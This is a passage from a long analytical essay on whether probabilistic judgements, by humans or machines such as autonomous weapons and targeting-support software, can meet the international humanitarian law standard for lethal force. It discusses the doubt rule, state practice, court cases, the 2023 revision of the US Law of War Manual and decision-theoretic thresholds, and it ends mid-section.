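# Can Probabilistic Judgement Meet the Legal Standard for Lethal Force in War? Human and Machine Decisions Compared

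## The decision to attack and the rules that govern it

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), consists of treaty and customary rules on how warring parties may fight. Its central rule forbids attacks on civilians. People applying this rule mostly work from partial evidence, such as a figure in a rifle scope, a phone intercept, a few hours of drone video, and increasingly the output of software that estimates how likely a person or building is to be a military target. Such evidence can make it likely that a target is military, but almost never certain. Lawyers, soldiers and engineers disagree over whether a decision based on probabilities can satisfy the law, and whether it matters if a person or a machine makes it.

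A death in eastern Afghanistan shows what a decision to attack involves. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) recounts it from the US military's own investigation. On the morning of 15 June 2008, American soldiers at an observation post watched Naiz Mohamed and his son digging beside a road in Paktika Province. At 8:00 the company commander, who thought the two were burying a bomb, authorized warning shots. Both men kept digging without reacting. At 8:02 the commander ordered the squad to shoot them. A rifle round hit Mohamed in the chest, and he died a minute later. His son was unharmed.

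The soldiers knew that two people were digging and filling near a road, and that warning shots had not stopped them. They did not know who the two were or what was in the ground, because four soldiers using several scopes could not see the trench. Some of what they could see suggested that the men were not planting a bomb. The digging was about 25 metres from the road, an unlikely spot for a device meant to hit vehicles, and neither man fled or made a threatening move. When the squad walked over afterwards, it found an irrigation trench that the two had been repairing with rocks. The officer who reviewed the investigation called the case a failure of "positive identification", the military term for establishing that a target is what the attacker takes it to be. He thought the commander could have moved his men for a better look without unacceptable risk.

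Distance and darkness make the same judgement harder. In *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, a US Army lawyer says that troops on the ground might recognize a man digging in the middle of the night as a farmer working on a ditch, while a helicopter crew might immediately think he is planting a bomb. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a US Joint Staff study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, names misidentification as the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and includes an airstrike on people digging next to a road as an example. The other main cause was collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians near a correctly identified target.

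### What the law says

Most of the relevant treaty text is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States has not. The Protocol also mainly governs wars between states, so lawyers assessing a case like Mohamed's turn to customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Much of the Protocol has a counterpart in customary law, though states dispute some details. Policing is a separate subject, with stricter law on lethal force.

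The basic rule is distinction. Those who fight must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Combatants are, roughly, members of the enemy's armed forces. They may not be attacked once they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and medical and religious personnel are protected throughout. Civilians lose their protection only while they participate directly in hostilities. A farmer participates directly while burying a bomb under a military road, but not while mending a ditch. The boundary between such clear cases is vague (see "Vague categories and uncertain facts").

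Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A house can therefore become a military objective if fighters turn it into a headquarters, and can stop being one when they leave.

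Two further rules deal with uncertainty. The verification duty, in Article 57(2)(a)(i), obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Feasible means practically possible, given the humanitarian and military considerations at the time. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, breaks the duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target in legal terms, and linking these findings to the particular person or object to be attacked. In Paktika, the soldiers would have had to observe the men, assess how much their scopes could show, decide whether the suspected conduct would count as direct participation, and establish that these two men were engaged in it.

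The doubt rule covers what remains uncertain after that. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) is narrower and covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that they are not in military use. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed, and national standards differ (see "How much doubt the law allows").

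An air strike in Iraq shows how the verification duty and the doubt rule fit together. On 21 September 2015 the US-led coalition destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul and killed four people. According to *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, an essay in Just Security, earlier intelligence had linked a neighbouring building to the Islamic State, and the coalition then collected 95 minutes of drone video over three days. The video showed unarmed men opening a gate for arriving vehicles, and no women or children. The coalition interpreted this as "access control" at a military site, did not find the absence of weapons unusual, and later concluded that the strike had been lawful. The essay disputes that conclusion because men opening a gate are as consistent with a family home as with a headquarters. On its reading of the verification duty, the footage brought the coalition no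 closer to verifying the target, and nothing in the published findings suggested that more surveillance was impossible. The doubt rule then applied to any doubt that remained.

Proportionality is a separate rule that is easy to confuse with these. Article 51 prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. That comparison presupposes a lawful target, and as Sari points out, the attacker has to verify the target before there is any military advantage to weigh.

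Soldiers mostly encounter this law through rules of engagement, the orders that tell them when they may fire. The American rules in force in 2008 allowed self-defence against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent", defined as the threat of imminent use of force. The investigators in Paktika used the same term, concluding that the squad had mistaken the digging for hostile intent. Hostile intent overlaps with direct participation, but the first term comes from military orders and the second from the treaty, and an attack has to comply with both the orders and the treaty.

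### Two ways to be wrong

Setting aside every other complication, the target is either lawful or not, and the attacker either attacks or holds fire. That gives four outcomes.

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful target** | Correct attack | False negative: the attacker wrongly judges a lawful target to be civilian |
| **Civilian or civilian object** | False positive: the attacker wrongly judges a civilian to be a lawful target | Correct restraint |

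The labels are based on the assumption that action follows judgement. A commander may recognize a lawful target but spare it for another reason, which is not an error of identification.

Mohamed's death was a false positive. If he had been planting a bomb and the squad had let him finish, that would have been a false negative, and the bomb might have killed or injured the soldiers or civilians in the next vehicle. On the same evidence, a more cautious attacker commits fewer false positives but more false negatives. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error.

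The table classifies results, but the law does not judge an attacker by results alone. The standard is what a reasonable person in the same position, with the information then available, would have believed and done. An officer who bombs a house on a hunch and happens to hit a headquarters has made a "correct attack" under the table's classification, but may still have broken the verification duty.

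Attackers also do not always find out which cell they were in. In Paktika the squad could walk to the trench and check, but after an air strike the main evidence is often more video or satellite imagery, which, as Mahanty notes, is poorly suited to finding bodies under rubble.

### Two meanings of probability

Suppose an observer puts the probability that a man is planting a bomb at 70 per cent. As a degree of belief, 70 per cent is how confident the observer is, given the evidence. The man either is planting a bomb or is not, and the uncertainty lies entirely in what the observer knows. Two observers can therefore assign different probabilities without either having reasoned badly. The helicopter crew may put the probability at 70 per cent while a patrol that can see the water channel puts it at 2 per cent.

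A probability can be read as a frequency, which is a share of cases in a group. If soldiers watched 200 people dig beside the roads of one district over a year, and 10 of them turned out to be planting bombs, the frequency for that group would be 5 per cent. Mohamed belonged to that group, but he also belonged to others, each with its own frequency, such as people who dig at eight in the morning, people who dig 25 metres from the road, and people who keep digging through warning shots.

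In practice, the two meanings have to be used together. An attacker has to decide about one man, which calls for a degree of belief. But testing whether someone's degrees of belief deserve trust requires collecting many of them and counting how often they came true. They are well calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the cases given a 90 per cent probability turn out to be true. Software has to be tested in the same way. If a program assigns the number 0.9 to a person on a screen, only a count of results over many cases can show whether that number is a probability in any useful sense.

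### Systems that advise and weapons that choose

Militaries use two kinds of machine in these decisions. A decision-support system gives people information or recommendations but leaves the decision to attack to them. For example, Project Maven, an American military programme, uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in drone video and satellite images, and passes the results to human analysts. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One example is the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980 against incoming missiles and aircraft, in settings where civilians are mostly absent. Sari explains that newer sensors and machine learning are likely to let militaries use such weapons against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place.

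The operator of an autonomous weapon normally chooses what kind of thing to attack by specifying a target profile, such as an armoured vehicle of a certain type. The weapon then searches an area for anything that matches.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish the two kinds of system by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian can fire at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person acts on it. They add that the distinction can be less clear in practice, since an operator who approves every recommendation contributes little beyond the approval.

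### Where identification happens

Armed forces run planned attacks through a formal process. In NATO's version, which Sari describes, commanders first specify the kinds of target they want. Analysts then find candidates, locate and describe them, and assess how much they matter to the enemy. Others check whether the intelligence is accurate and current and, in a validation review, whether each candidate is a lawful military objective and the rules of engagement allow an attack. Targets that pass go forward for ranking and approval. The crew or unit carrying out the attack must positively identify the target before firing.

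Attackers therefore have to identify a target at least twice. During validation, they assess whether the person or object in the target file is a lawful target. Just before the attack, they check that they are aiming at the target described in the file. Both identifications need to be right, because a crew can correctly find a house that was put on its list by mistake. Much of the file comes from intelligence analysts, and *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* warns that commanders and lawyers may put too much confidence in an identification if they do not understand the weaknesses of such analysis, including common cognitive biases.

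The military uses the term "dynamic targeting" for urgent attacks on targets that turn up too late for the planned process. Staff apply the same criteria in a compressed form, and American doctrine accepts that they may describe these targets in less detail before the attack. Troops who fire in self-defence may have even less time. In Paktika, two minutes passed between the warning shots and the order to kill. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic considers unplanned air strikes more troubling for civilians than planned ones.

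People can use decision-support systems at any stage, from the first search for possible targets to the last check. Autonomous weapons operate at the end, matching what their sensors detect against a profile that people drew up earlier.

### The argument in four premises

The case that a decision based on probabilities can satisfy the law rests on four premises:

1. The law permits attack despite some doubt.
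2. What the law asks for by way of certainty can be met by a probability.
3. The probability in hand can be relied on.
4. The law requires nothing that a probability cannot supply, such as evidence about this individual or a human decision-maker.

If all four premises hold, a person, a machine or the two together can meet the legal standard with a probabilistic judgement. The argument needs all four. If premise 1 is false, for instance, even a perfectly calibrated judgement of 99 per cent falls short. Reading a treaty cannot settle premise 3, unlike the others, because whether it holds may depend on the sensor, crew or battlefield.

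"How much doubt the law allows" tests premise 1. Two sections cover premise 2. "Turning the legal standard into a probability" covers where the threshold lies, meaning the lowest probability at which attack is permitted, and "Vague categories and uncertain facts" covers what a probability can do when the legal category itself is unclear. Four sections cover premise 3. "Base rates and what an accuracy figure leaves out" and "When a machine's confidence score can be trusted" deal with the numbers, "How people judge whether a target is hostile" with unaided human judgement, and "What happens when people and machines decide together" with human and machine judgement combined. The two requirements in premise 4 each have a section, "Whether statistics can justify killing a particular person" and "Whether the law requires a human to decide".

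## How much doubt the law allows

Premise 1 is that the law permits attack despite some doubt. Few governments, if any, read the doubt rule literally, though a literal reading would seem to refute the premise. Even a soldier who is 99 per cent sure of a target has some doubt, so on that reading almost nobody could ever lawfully attack a person. The history of the rule's drafting helps to explain why so few governments read it that way.

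### From "ensure" to "everything feasible"

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that prepared the drafts of Additional Protocol I, at first wanted a stricter rule. Its draft rules of the 1950s asked attackers to make sure that their objectives were military and "duly identified". According to Sari, critics at a 1971 meeting of government experts complained that this wording put too heavy a burden on commanders who lacked the intelligence to be certain. In 1973 the ICRC offered two alternative versions, under which planners either "shall ensure" correct identification or would take "all reasonable steps to ensure" it.

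At the diplomatic conference that negotiated the Protocol, the British delegation backed the second version because it thought the first implied an absolute duty that no attacker could realistically meet. Belgium's delegate explained the difference using a distinction from continental civil law. A person breaches a duty of result whenever the result is not achieved, but breaches a duty of means, or conduct, only by failing to make the required effort. A doctor, for example, owes a patient competent treatment but not a cure. Belgium thought the duty to take precautions in attack could only be one of means, and the conference settled on "everything feasible".

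An attacker can therefore comply with the verification duty without reaching certainty, but this does not establish premise 1. A helicopter crew might use every sensor it has and conclude that a man is probably a farmer. The crew has then met its duty to verify, but that does not give it the right to shoot. Articles 50(1) and 52(3), which have their own drafting history, govern how to treat the remaining doubt.

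Nasu and Watts (2023), in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, review the conference records. In the article on persons, delegates replaced "presumed" to be a civilian with "considered" to be one. They wanted to avoid confusion with a separate rule that presumes certain captured fighters to be prisoners of war, and several delegations also wanted wording that a soldier could follow. Nasu and Watts think the aim was modest, to break armies' habit of shooting first and asking questions later. The article on objects kept the word "presumed". An attempt to exempt buildings in the zone where opposing forces are in contact failed, even though defenders routinely occupy houses there and the conference's rapporteur warned against a rule that everyone knew armies were unlikely to follow. The written rule therefore gives even a house on the front line the benefit of the doubt.

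Schmitt, a scholar of targeting law at West Point, concludes from the negotiating record in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023) that the drafters never meant doubt as such to rule out an attack. Townley notes in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards* (2017) that a number of states likewise put on record their understanding that a small doubt should not stop a commander from attacking.

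### How states read the rule

States that agree on this much still describe the permitted doubt in different words. Sari sets out the main wordings, most of them from military manuals.

| Reading | What it asks of the attacker |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Call for more information even if there is only slight doubt |
| United Kingdom | Give the benefit of the doubt where there is "substantial doubt" |
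| Norway | Attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | Have "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful |
| United States | Hold an honest and genuine belief, in good faith, that goes beyond "mere speculation" |

The ICRC commentary looks like the strictest of these, and according to Sari many lawyers reject it as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Where fighters live among civilians, there will almost always be slight doubt. But the commentary is about when to keep looking, not when to hold fire. A crew with a drone overhead and no deadline loses little by looking again, so a duty to do so is not obviously absurd. In later guidance on direct participation in hostilities, the ICRC asked only for the certainty "that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances".

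Norway's standard is the only one that translates directly into a number, since "more likely than not" means above 50 per cent. Taken alone, that threshold is low. If an army's probabilities were accurate and it attacked people at 51 per cent every time, nearly half of those it attacked would be civilians. However, the Norwegian manual makes this a minimum requirement for any attack. As Nasu and Watts point out, the same section also has the attacker weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

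The British formula, which the United Kingdom also recorded as a reservation when it joined the Protocol, does not specify how much doubt is allowed. If an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a man is a civilian, it is hard to say whether that doubt is "substantial". "Reasonable certainty" sounds more demanding. French forces have to establish it when they analyse the target and again before they engage. Spain's manual requires an attacker in doubt to seek more information until reasonably certain. NATO and American doctrine use the same phrase to define positive identification, and Israel gave it as the standard for its attacks in Gaza in 2014.

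John Merriam, an American military lawyer, objects, however, that the phrase "reasonable certainty" suggests a fixed quantity of evidence, when a small unit under fire can reasonably act on much less than a headquarters with time and surveillance to spare. Sari adds that armies' standards for positive identification are best understood as policy, so they are weak evidence of what the law requires.

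The American standard sets no fixed level of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risks to civilians and to friendly forces, and the military advantage expected. The standard does rule out attacking a person merely for being a man of military age. Expert groups have been just as reluctant to name a level. A manual on air and missile warfare asks whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back, and the *Tallinn Manual*, on cyber operations, calls the required level of doubt "unsettled".

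Under all of these readings, an attacker may act despite some doubt, so premise 1 has solid support from the states that drafted, joined or commented on the rule. How much doubt is too much is still disputed, and many lawyers argue that the limit should vary with what is at stake (see "Turning the legal standard into a probability").

### Why "near certainty" was policy

A stricter standard, "near certainty", became well known through American strikes on suspected terrorists outside active war zones. President Obama's guidance required near certainty that the approved target was present and that no civilians would be injured or killed. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered the requirement for the target's presence to reasonable certainty but kept the one for civilian harm. *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, an essay in Just Security, explains what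 kind of rule the near certainty standard was.

The conditions were presidential guidance, which a president could suspend or modify for a particular operation or area, whereas no president can waive a legal minimum in that way. The first condition also required officials to know that a specific individual was present, which the law does not require. If everyone in a group of enemy fighters is a lawful target, the law allows an attack on the group whether or not a particular commander is among them. Relaxing that condition therefore raised no legal problem by itself.

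But the Just Security essay warns against assuming that the law always requires much less. When senior officials have weeks to decide, ample surveillance, several chances to strike and no threat to their own forces, settling for weak evidence would be unreasonable, and the law may require something close to near certainty. Withdrawing the policy does not change that legal requirement.

### What courts have required

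International judges have mostly assessed attackers by what someone in their position could reasonably have believed. The leading case concerns Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. In its 2003 judgment, the trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant.

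To apply this to shootings in Sarajevo, the judges had to reconstruct what a sniper could have seen. Townley lists the factors they considered: how far the victim was from the likely source of fire and from the front line, whether there was fighting or military activity nearby, the victim's age, sex and clothing, what the victim seemed to be doing, and how good the light and the view were. None of these is conclusive alone. The judges weighed them as evidence of how reasonable a belief was, and a belief can be reasonable even if the attacker has some doubt.

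In the 2019 appeal judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, the judges used a parallel test for objects, asking whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was making an effective contribution to military action. In the earlier case against Pavle Strugar, whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik, asserting that enemy troops might have been inside the walls was not a defence. Sari recounts that the trial chamber looked for credible intelligence to support that claim and found none.

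Israel's Supreme Court used the most demanding language. Its 2006 Targeted Killings judgment, on the state's policy of killing suspected militants, required "well based information" before the army could treat a civilian as taking a direct part in hostilities. Information about the person's identity and activity had to be "most thoroughly verified", and the court called the army's burden "heavy". But it did not require certainty or set a percentage. The court may have used such strict language partly because these operations often leave time for checking, and because it was setting conditions for future attacks rather than deciding whether to convict someone for a past one.

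When a soldier is deciding whether to fire, doubt favours the possible civilian, but when a court tries that soldier, doubt favours the accused. In *Galić* the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. An acquittal may therefore mean only that the prosecution failed to rule out such a belief, so it is poor evidence that the attack satisfied the doubt rule.

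Courts also have to judge past attacks from incomplete records. Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* (2025), argues that military decision-makers and outside reviewers increasingly apply the same law in different ways, and stresses that civilian deaths alone do not prove that an attacker targeted civilians. The trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina illustrates the danger of inferring intent from results. The trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful objective as evidence of unlawful attack. According to Townley, 4.5 per cent of the attacks were unlawful by that measure, and the judges inferred criminal intent from them. Military lawyers protested that this judged a commander by the effects of his attacks instead of by what he knew and intended. The appeals chamber acquitted Gotovina in 2012.

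### The American presumption

Because the United States has not joined the Protocol, its position on doubt depends on how it reads customary law. In the first edition of its *Law of War Manual*, in 2015, the Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any legal presumption of civilian status. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a report published for the American Society of International Law, the department objected that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to neglect their own duty to keep military objectives apart from civilians. Even in 2015, the department forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

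Academics and politicians criticized the denial for years. In 2016 Oona Hathaway, Marty Lederman and Schmitt proposed that the manual recognize a presumption of civilian status in at least three situations: when a commander has little or no reason to think that someone belongs to the enemy, when most of the evidence suggests that the person is a civilian, and when the commander is not "fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target. In March 2022 the department's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, promised Congress a review, and the department published a revised manual on 31 July 2023.

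Under the revised text, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption is the "starting point" for a good-faith judgement. Commanders may still attack "even if they have some doubt", as long as they decide in good faith on the information available, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other obligations to reduce harm to civilians. A footnote adds that the presumption does not apply courtroom rules of evidence to combat.

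The department also added a list of feasible checks. Attackers can review how reliable their information is, consult lists of sites they must not strike, re-examine old target approvals, gather more surveillance, or issue a warning and see how people react. The squad in Paktika tried something like a warning when it fired warning shots. It learned little from Mohamed's lack of reaction, because both a bomb-layer and a farmer might have kept digging.

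It is unclear how many decisions the change affects. Neither version lets a unit attack a man when it knows only that he is walking along a road. Under the 2015 text the attack would be based on speculation, and under the 2023 text the unit must presume that he is a civilian. Once there is real evidence that he is a fighter, both versions leave the decision to a good-faith assessment. The revision probably matters most when the evidence is weak, because it makes clear that a person must be treated as a civilian unless the attacker has a reason to treat him as a target.

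Several military lawyers objected to the new wording. Nasu and Watts argue that it goes further than the states that joined the Protocol have accepted. The Protocol's drafters deliberately removed "presumed" from the article on persons, and its doubt rule applies only when there is doubt, whereas the American text makes the presumption the starting point for every decision. Nasu and Watts also think it is unsettled whether customary law contains such a presumption at all. The ICRC's study of customary law does not list one among its formal rules, although its commentary gives the idea some support. Schmitt disagrees with Nasu and Watts about customary law. For persons, he cites a 2004 appeal judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal. For objects, he cites a 1997 letter to the US Senate in which the US government described the equivalent rule in a treaty on mines as already customary.

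The practical worry is that a presumption of civilian status will make soldiers hesitate. Nasu and Watts ask whether a soldier who must presume that someone is a civilian may aim at him or measure the range before overcoming the presumption. Dunlap (2023), in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, argues that the change could endanger both civilians and troops. Schmitt accepts that the word "presumption" might make troops too cautious, since soldiers ask themselves whether a target is lawful, not whether they have rebutted a presumption. But he thinks training can deal with this. If the revision changes as few decisions as the example above suggests, both the fear of hesitation and the hope that the new text alone will save many civilians are probably overstated.

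Lawyers also disagree about whether the revision described what American forces were already doing. Michael Meier, an Army legal adviser, said it did. But an article in Lawfare pointed out that the Army's own legal handbook had stated that the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law. *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, another post in Articles of War, the West Point law blog, says the joint doctrine Meier relied on contains neither "presume" nor "presumption".

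The 2023 text still appears to be in force. In August 2026 Sari cited the July 2023 edition as current. The staff and safeguards around it have changed much more. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams whose job was to limit civilian harm. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026).

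Cuts like these could reduce what the duty to verify targets requires, because the duty extends only to what is feasible and a military with fewer analysts can check less. Kimberley Trapp, whose work Sari cites, argues that the duty also obliges states to develop as much information-gathering capacity as their resources allow. If Trapp is right, a government cannot reduce its obligations by dismissing analysts.

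### When the attacker is mistaken

An attacker who acts despite doubt will sometimes kill a civilian by mistake. This raises three questions: whether the attacker broke the rule of distinction, whether they breached the duty to verify the target, and whether anyone committed a war crime. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), which analyses the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, warns that public debate often treats these as one question.

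Lawyers disagree most about distinction. On one view the test is objective, so an attack directed at a civilian object breaks the rule even if the attacker was honest and careful, though the mistake may reduce or remove the attacker's blame. The American position, and the wording of *Galić*, make the attacker's reasonable belief part of the rule itself, so only an unreasonable mistake breaks it. A third view relies on the treaty's ban on making civilians the "object" of attack. Townley observes that the object of an attack presumably depends on what the attacker intended to hit. Taken to its conclusion, this would mean that even a careless attacker who sincerely aims at fighters has not broken distinction, and the fault lies in the failure to verify.

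Each view leads to a different conclusion about the Paktika shooting. The company commander honestly believed that the two men were burying a bomb. On the objective view, the squad broke the rule when it shot a farmer. If the test is reasonable belief, the answer depends on whether the commander's belief was reasonable when his soldiers could not see the trench. If only his intention counts, he did not break this rule, because he meant to attack a bomb-layer.

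The objective view is the hardest to reconcile with premise 1. If it is correct, the law can permit a decision at the moment of attack and still class the result as a violation. An attacker who is right 95 per cent of the time would break the rule of distinction in one case out of twenty, however well each decision was made. The state might owe compensation for those cases even if no individual was at fault. The reasonable-belief view avoids this result and fits better with a treaty that includes an express rule for attackers who are in doubt.

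The verification duty is easier to apply to mistakes, because it concerns conduct. An attacker complies by making every feasible check, even if the conclusion is wrong, and breaches the duty by skipping one, however sincere the belief. If the reviewing officer was right that the Paktika squad could have got a better look, the commander breached the duty whichever view of distinction is correct. The duty can be breached even when the belief is reasonable. A pilot may reasonably trust a target file, given the information in the cockpit, but if analysts compiled that file from old records without looking at a recent photograph, the people who planned the attack have not done everything feasible.

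Neither breach is by itself a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects, and Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. An honest mistake normally does so even when it is unreasonable, because a person who believes that a house is a headquarters does not intend to attack a house full of civilians. Even gross negligence is not enough, according to Just Security's Minab analysis.

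Other courts have given more weight to reasonableness. After the Second World War an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of laying waste to northern Norway because, on the facts as they appeared to him, he could have concluded that the situation required it. In *Galić* the trial chamber held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly but not negligently. But it also held that the prosecution could succeed by showing that the accused should have been aware of the victims' civilian status, which is close to a negligence test and hard to reconcile with the first holding. Under that test an honest but unreasonable mistake might not be a defence.

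National law can cover cases that the Rome Statute does not. Article 92 of the American military code, which applies only to uniformed personnel, punishes dereliction of duty, even when it is only negligent. The prosecutor must prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it. The Minab analysis considers this charge more realistic than a war crimes charge when a strike results from a failure to check.

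These doctrines all fit most easily when the attacker held a definite belief that turned out to be false. Someone who acts on a probability may not have held such a belief. Suppose a commander puts the chance that a man is a fighter at 80 per cent, orders the attack, and kills a farmer. The commander knew there was a one in five chance of killing a civilian and, if the estimate was sound, was not mistaken about that risk. Where recklessness is enough for a war crime, the commander's defence has to be that the law allowed a risk of that size.

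## Turning the legal standard into a probability

A commander who is 80 per cent sure of a target needs to know whether that is enough. Premise 2 is that a probability can meet the degree of certainty the law requires. However, apart from Norway's "more likely than not", the official wordings do not express that requirement as a number. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to derive a number from what is at stake. The method suits doubt about facts, such as whether a man is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. Doubt about whether known conduct counts as direct participation raises other problems (see "Vague categories and uncertain facts").

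### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the target is lawful. Compared with holding fire, a correct attack gains B and a mistaken attack costs C. B includes any deaths that the attack prevents, so it already covers the harm of a false negative. C is the harm of a false positive. The expected value of attacking is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is:

pB − (1 − p)C

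Holding fire counts as zero, so the balance favours attack when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore:

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of C to B.

| Harm of a mistaken attack | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times the gain from a correct one (C = 9B) | 9 / 10 | 0.9 |
| Equal to the gain (C = B) | 1 / 2 | 0.5 |
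| A quarter of the gain (C = B/4) | 0.25 / 1.25 | 0.2 |

The first row might fit a suspected low-level fighter asleep in a farmhouse, whose death would change little. The last might fit a driver who may be about to blow up a truck outside a full barracks, where letting a real bomber through would kill many more people than shooting a harmless driver. With the values in that row, the guards should shoot even if the driver is four times as likely to be harmless as to be a bomber.

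Choosing a threshold also implies a ratio of C to B, equal to the threshold divided by one minus the threshold. A headquarters that forbids attacks below a probability of 0.95 is in effect treating a mistaken attack as 19 times as bad as a correct one is good. (Over many strikes, such a threshold still allows some mistakes; see "Whether statistics can justify killing a particular person".) A literal reading of the doubt rule requires a threshold of 1, which no finite ratio produces, so it means that no military gain can justify any risk of error.

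### The case against a fixed number

Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the law sets no fixed threshold of certainty. They say that commanders do not require the same certainty for every target, and that a single level would ignore the balance between military necessity and humanity on which the other targeting rules rest. Proportionality already weighs civilian harm against military advantage, so heavy harm can be lawful if the advantage is very great, and slight harm can be unlawful if the advantage is small. They think doubt about a target's identity should be treated the same way, so that an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable.

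Much of the official material supports a standard that varies with the circumstances. The ICRC, in its guidance on direct participation, tells attackers to consider how urgent the situation is and what harm a wrong decision would do to their own forces and to protected people. Britain stated in its reservation to the Protocol that the doubt rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. Some authorities instead set a high standard that does not change with the circumstances. According to the Just Security essay on the Razzo strike, the Netherlands gives a person of uncertain status the benefit of the doubt until there is proof to the contrary, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone adopted a similar "any doubt" standard.

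Schmitt and Schauss write their test as an inequality:

VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH

VDE is the value of the effect that the attacker wants, and PDE is the probability of achieving it. VUH is the weight of the unintended harm if the target turns out to be civilian, and PUH is the probability of that harm. To achieve the effect, the attacker must have identified the target correctly, the weapon must kill or destroy it, and its loss must hurt the enemy. For the unintended harm to occur, the identification must be wrong and the weapon must work. If the weapon is equally likely to work in both cases, that factor cancels out, leaving p > C/(B + C). Here p is the probability that the identification is correct, C is the weight of the unintended harm, and B is the value of the effect, reduced if the target's loss would contribute only partly to it.

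These extra terms can change the threshold. If a deputy can replace an insurgent leader within a day, killing the leader achieves less, so B shrinks and the threshold rises. The weapon may also be more likely to work on the wrong building than on the right one. Suppose B and C are equal, and a bomb has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a hardened bunker but is certain to destroy an ordinary house. If the attacker is unsure whether the target is the bunker or a house, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because the bomb is twice as likely to destroy a house.

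Schmitt and Schauss would not put numbers into their inequality. They think nobody can measure the value of an effect precisely, although competent commanders generally have a sense of how much a target matters. They don't specify a level of certainty for any kind of target, and the only fixed limit they recognize is that an attack must rest on more than speculation.

That gives a soldier little guidance. Corn (2012), in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, also wants the standard to vary, but in steps that commanders could learn in advance. Corn borrows from American search and seizure law, which requires police to have more information the more they intrude on someone, but replaces the degree of intrusion with the consequences of a mistaken attack. As Schmitt and Schauss summarize the proposal, "reasonable suspicion" would be enough for enemy soldiers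 and military equipment, and "probable cause" for objects normally in civilian use. Attacking a civilian who seems to be taking a direct part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the civilian is more likely than not to be taking part. Unconventional targets far from active fighting would require something like clear and convincing proof.

Steps of this kind suit people who have no time to weigh values. Corn cites a Marine battalion commander who said a rifleman's decision to shoot takes about three seconds. But the analogy is weak at the lower steps. In American law, reasonable suspicion allows an officer to stop someone and pat down their outer clothing, which is a small intrusion, whereas an attack can kill whichever step is used to justify it. Corn does not want domestic criminal law to define the law of targeting, and accepts that any test will depend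 on the good faith of the person applying it. If "more likely than not" is only the third step, the two below it presumably allow attacks on targets that are probably civilian.

### Attacking people who are probably civilians

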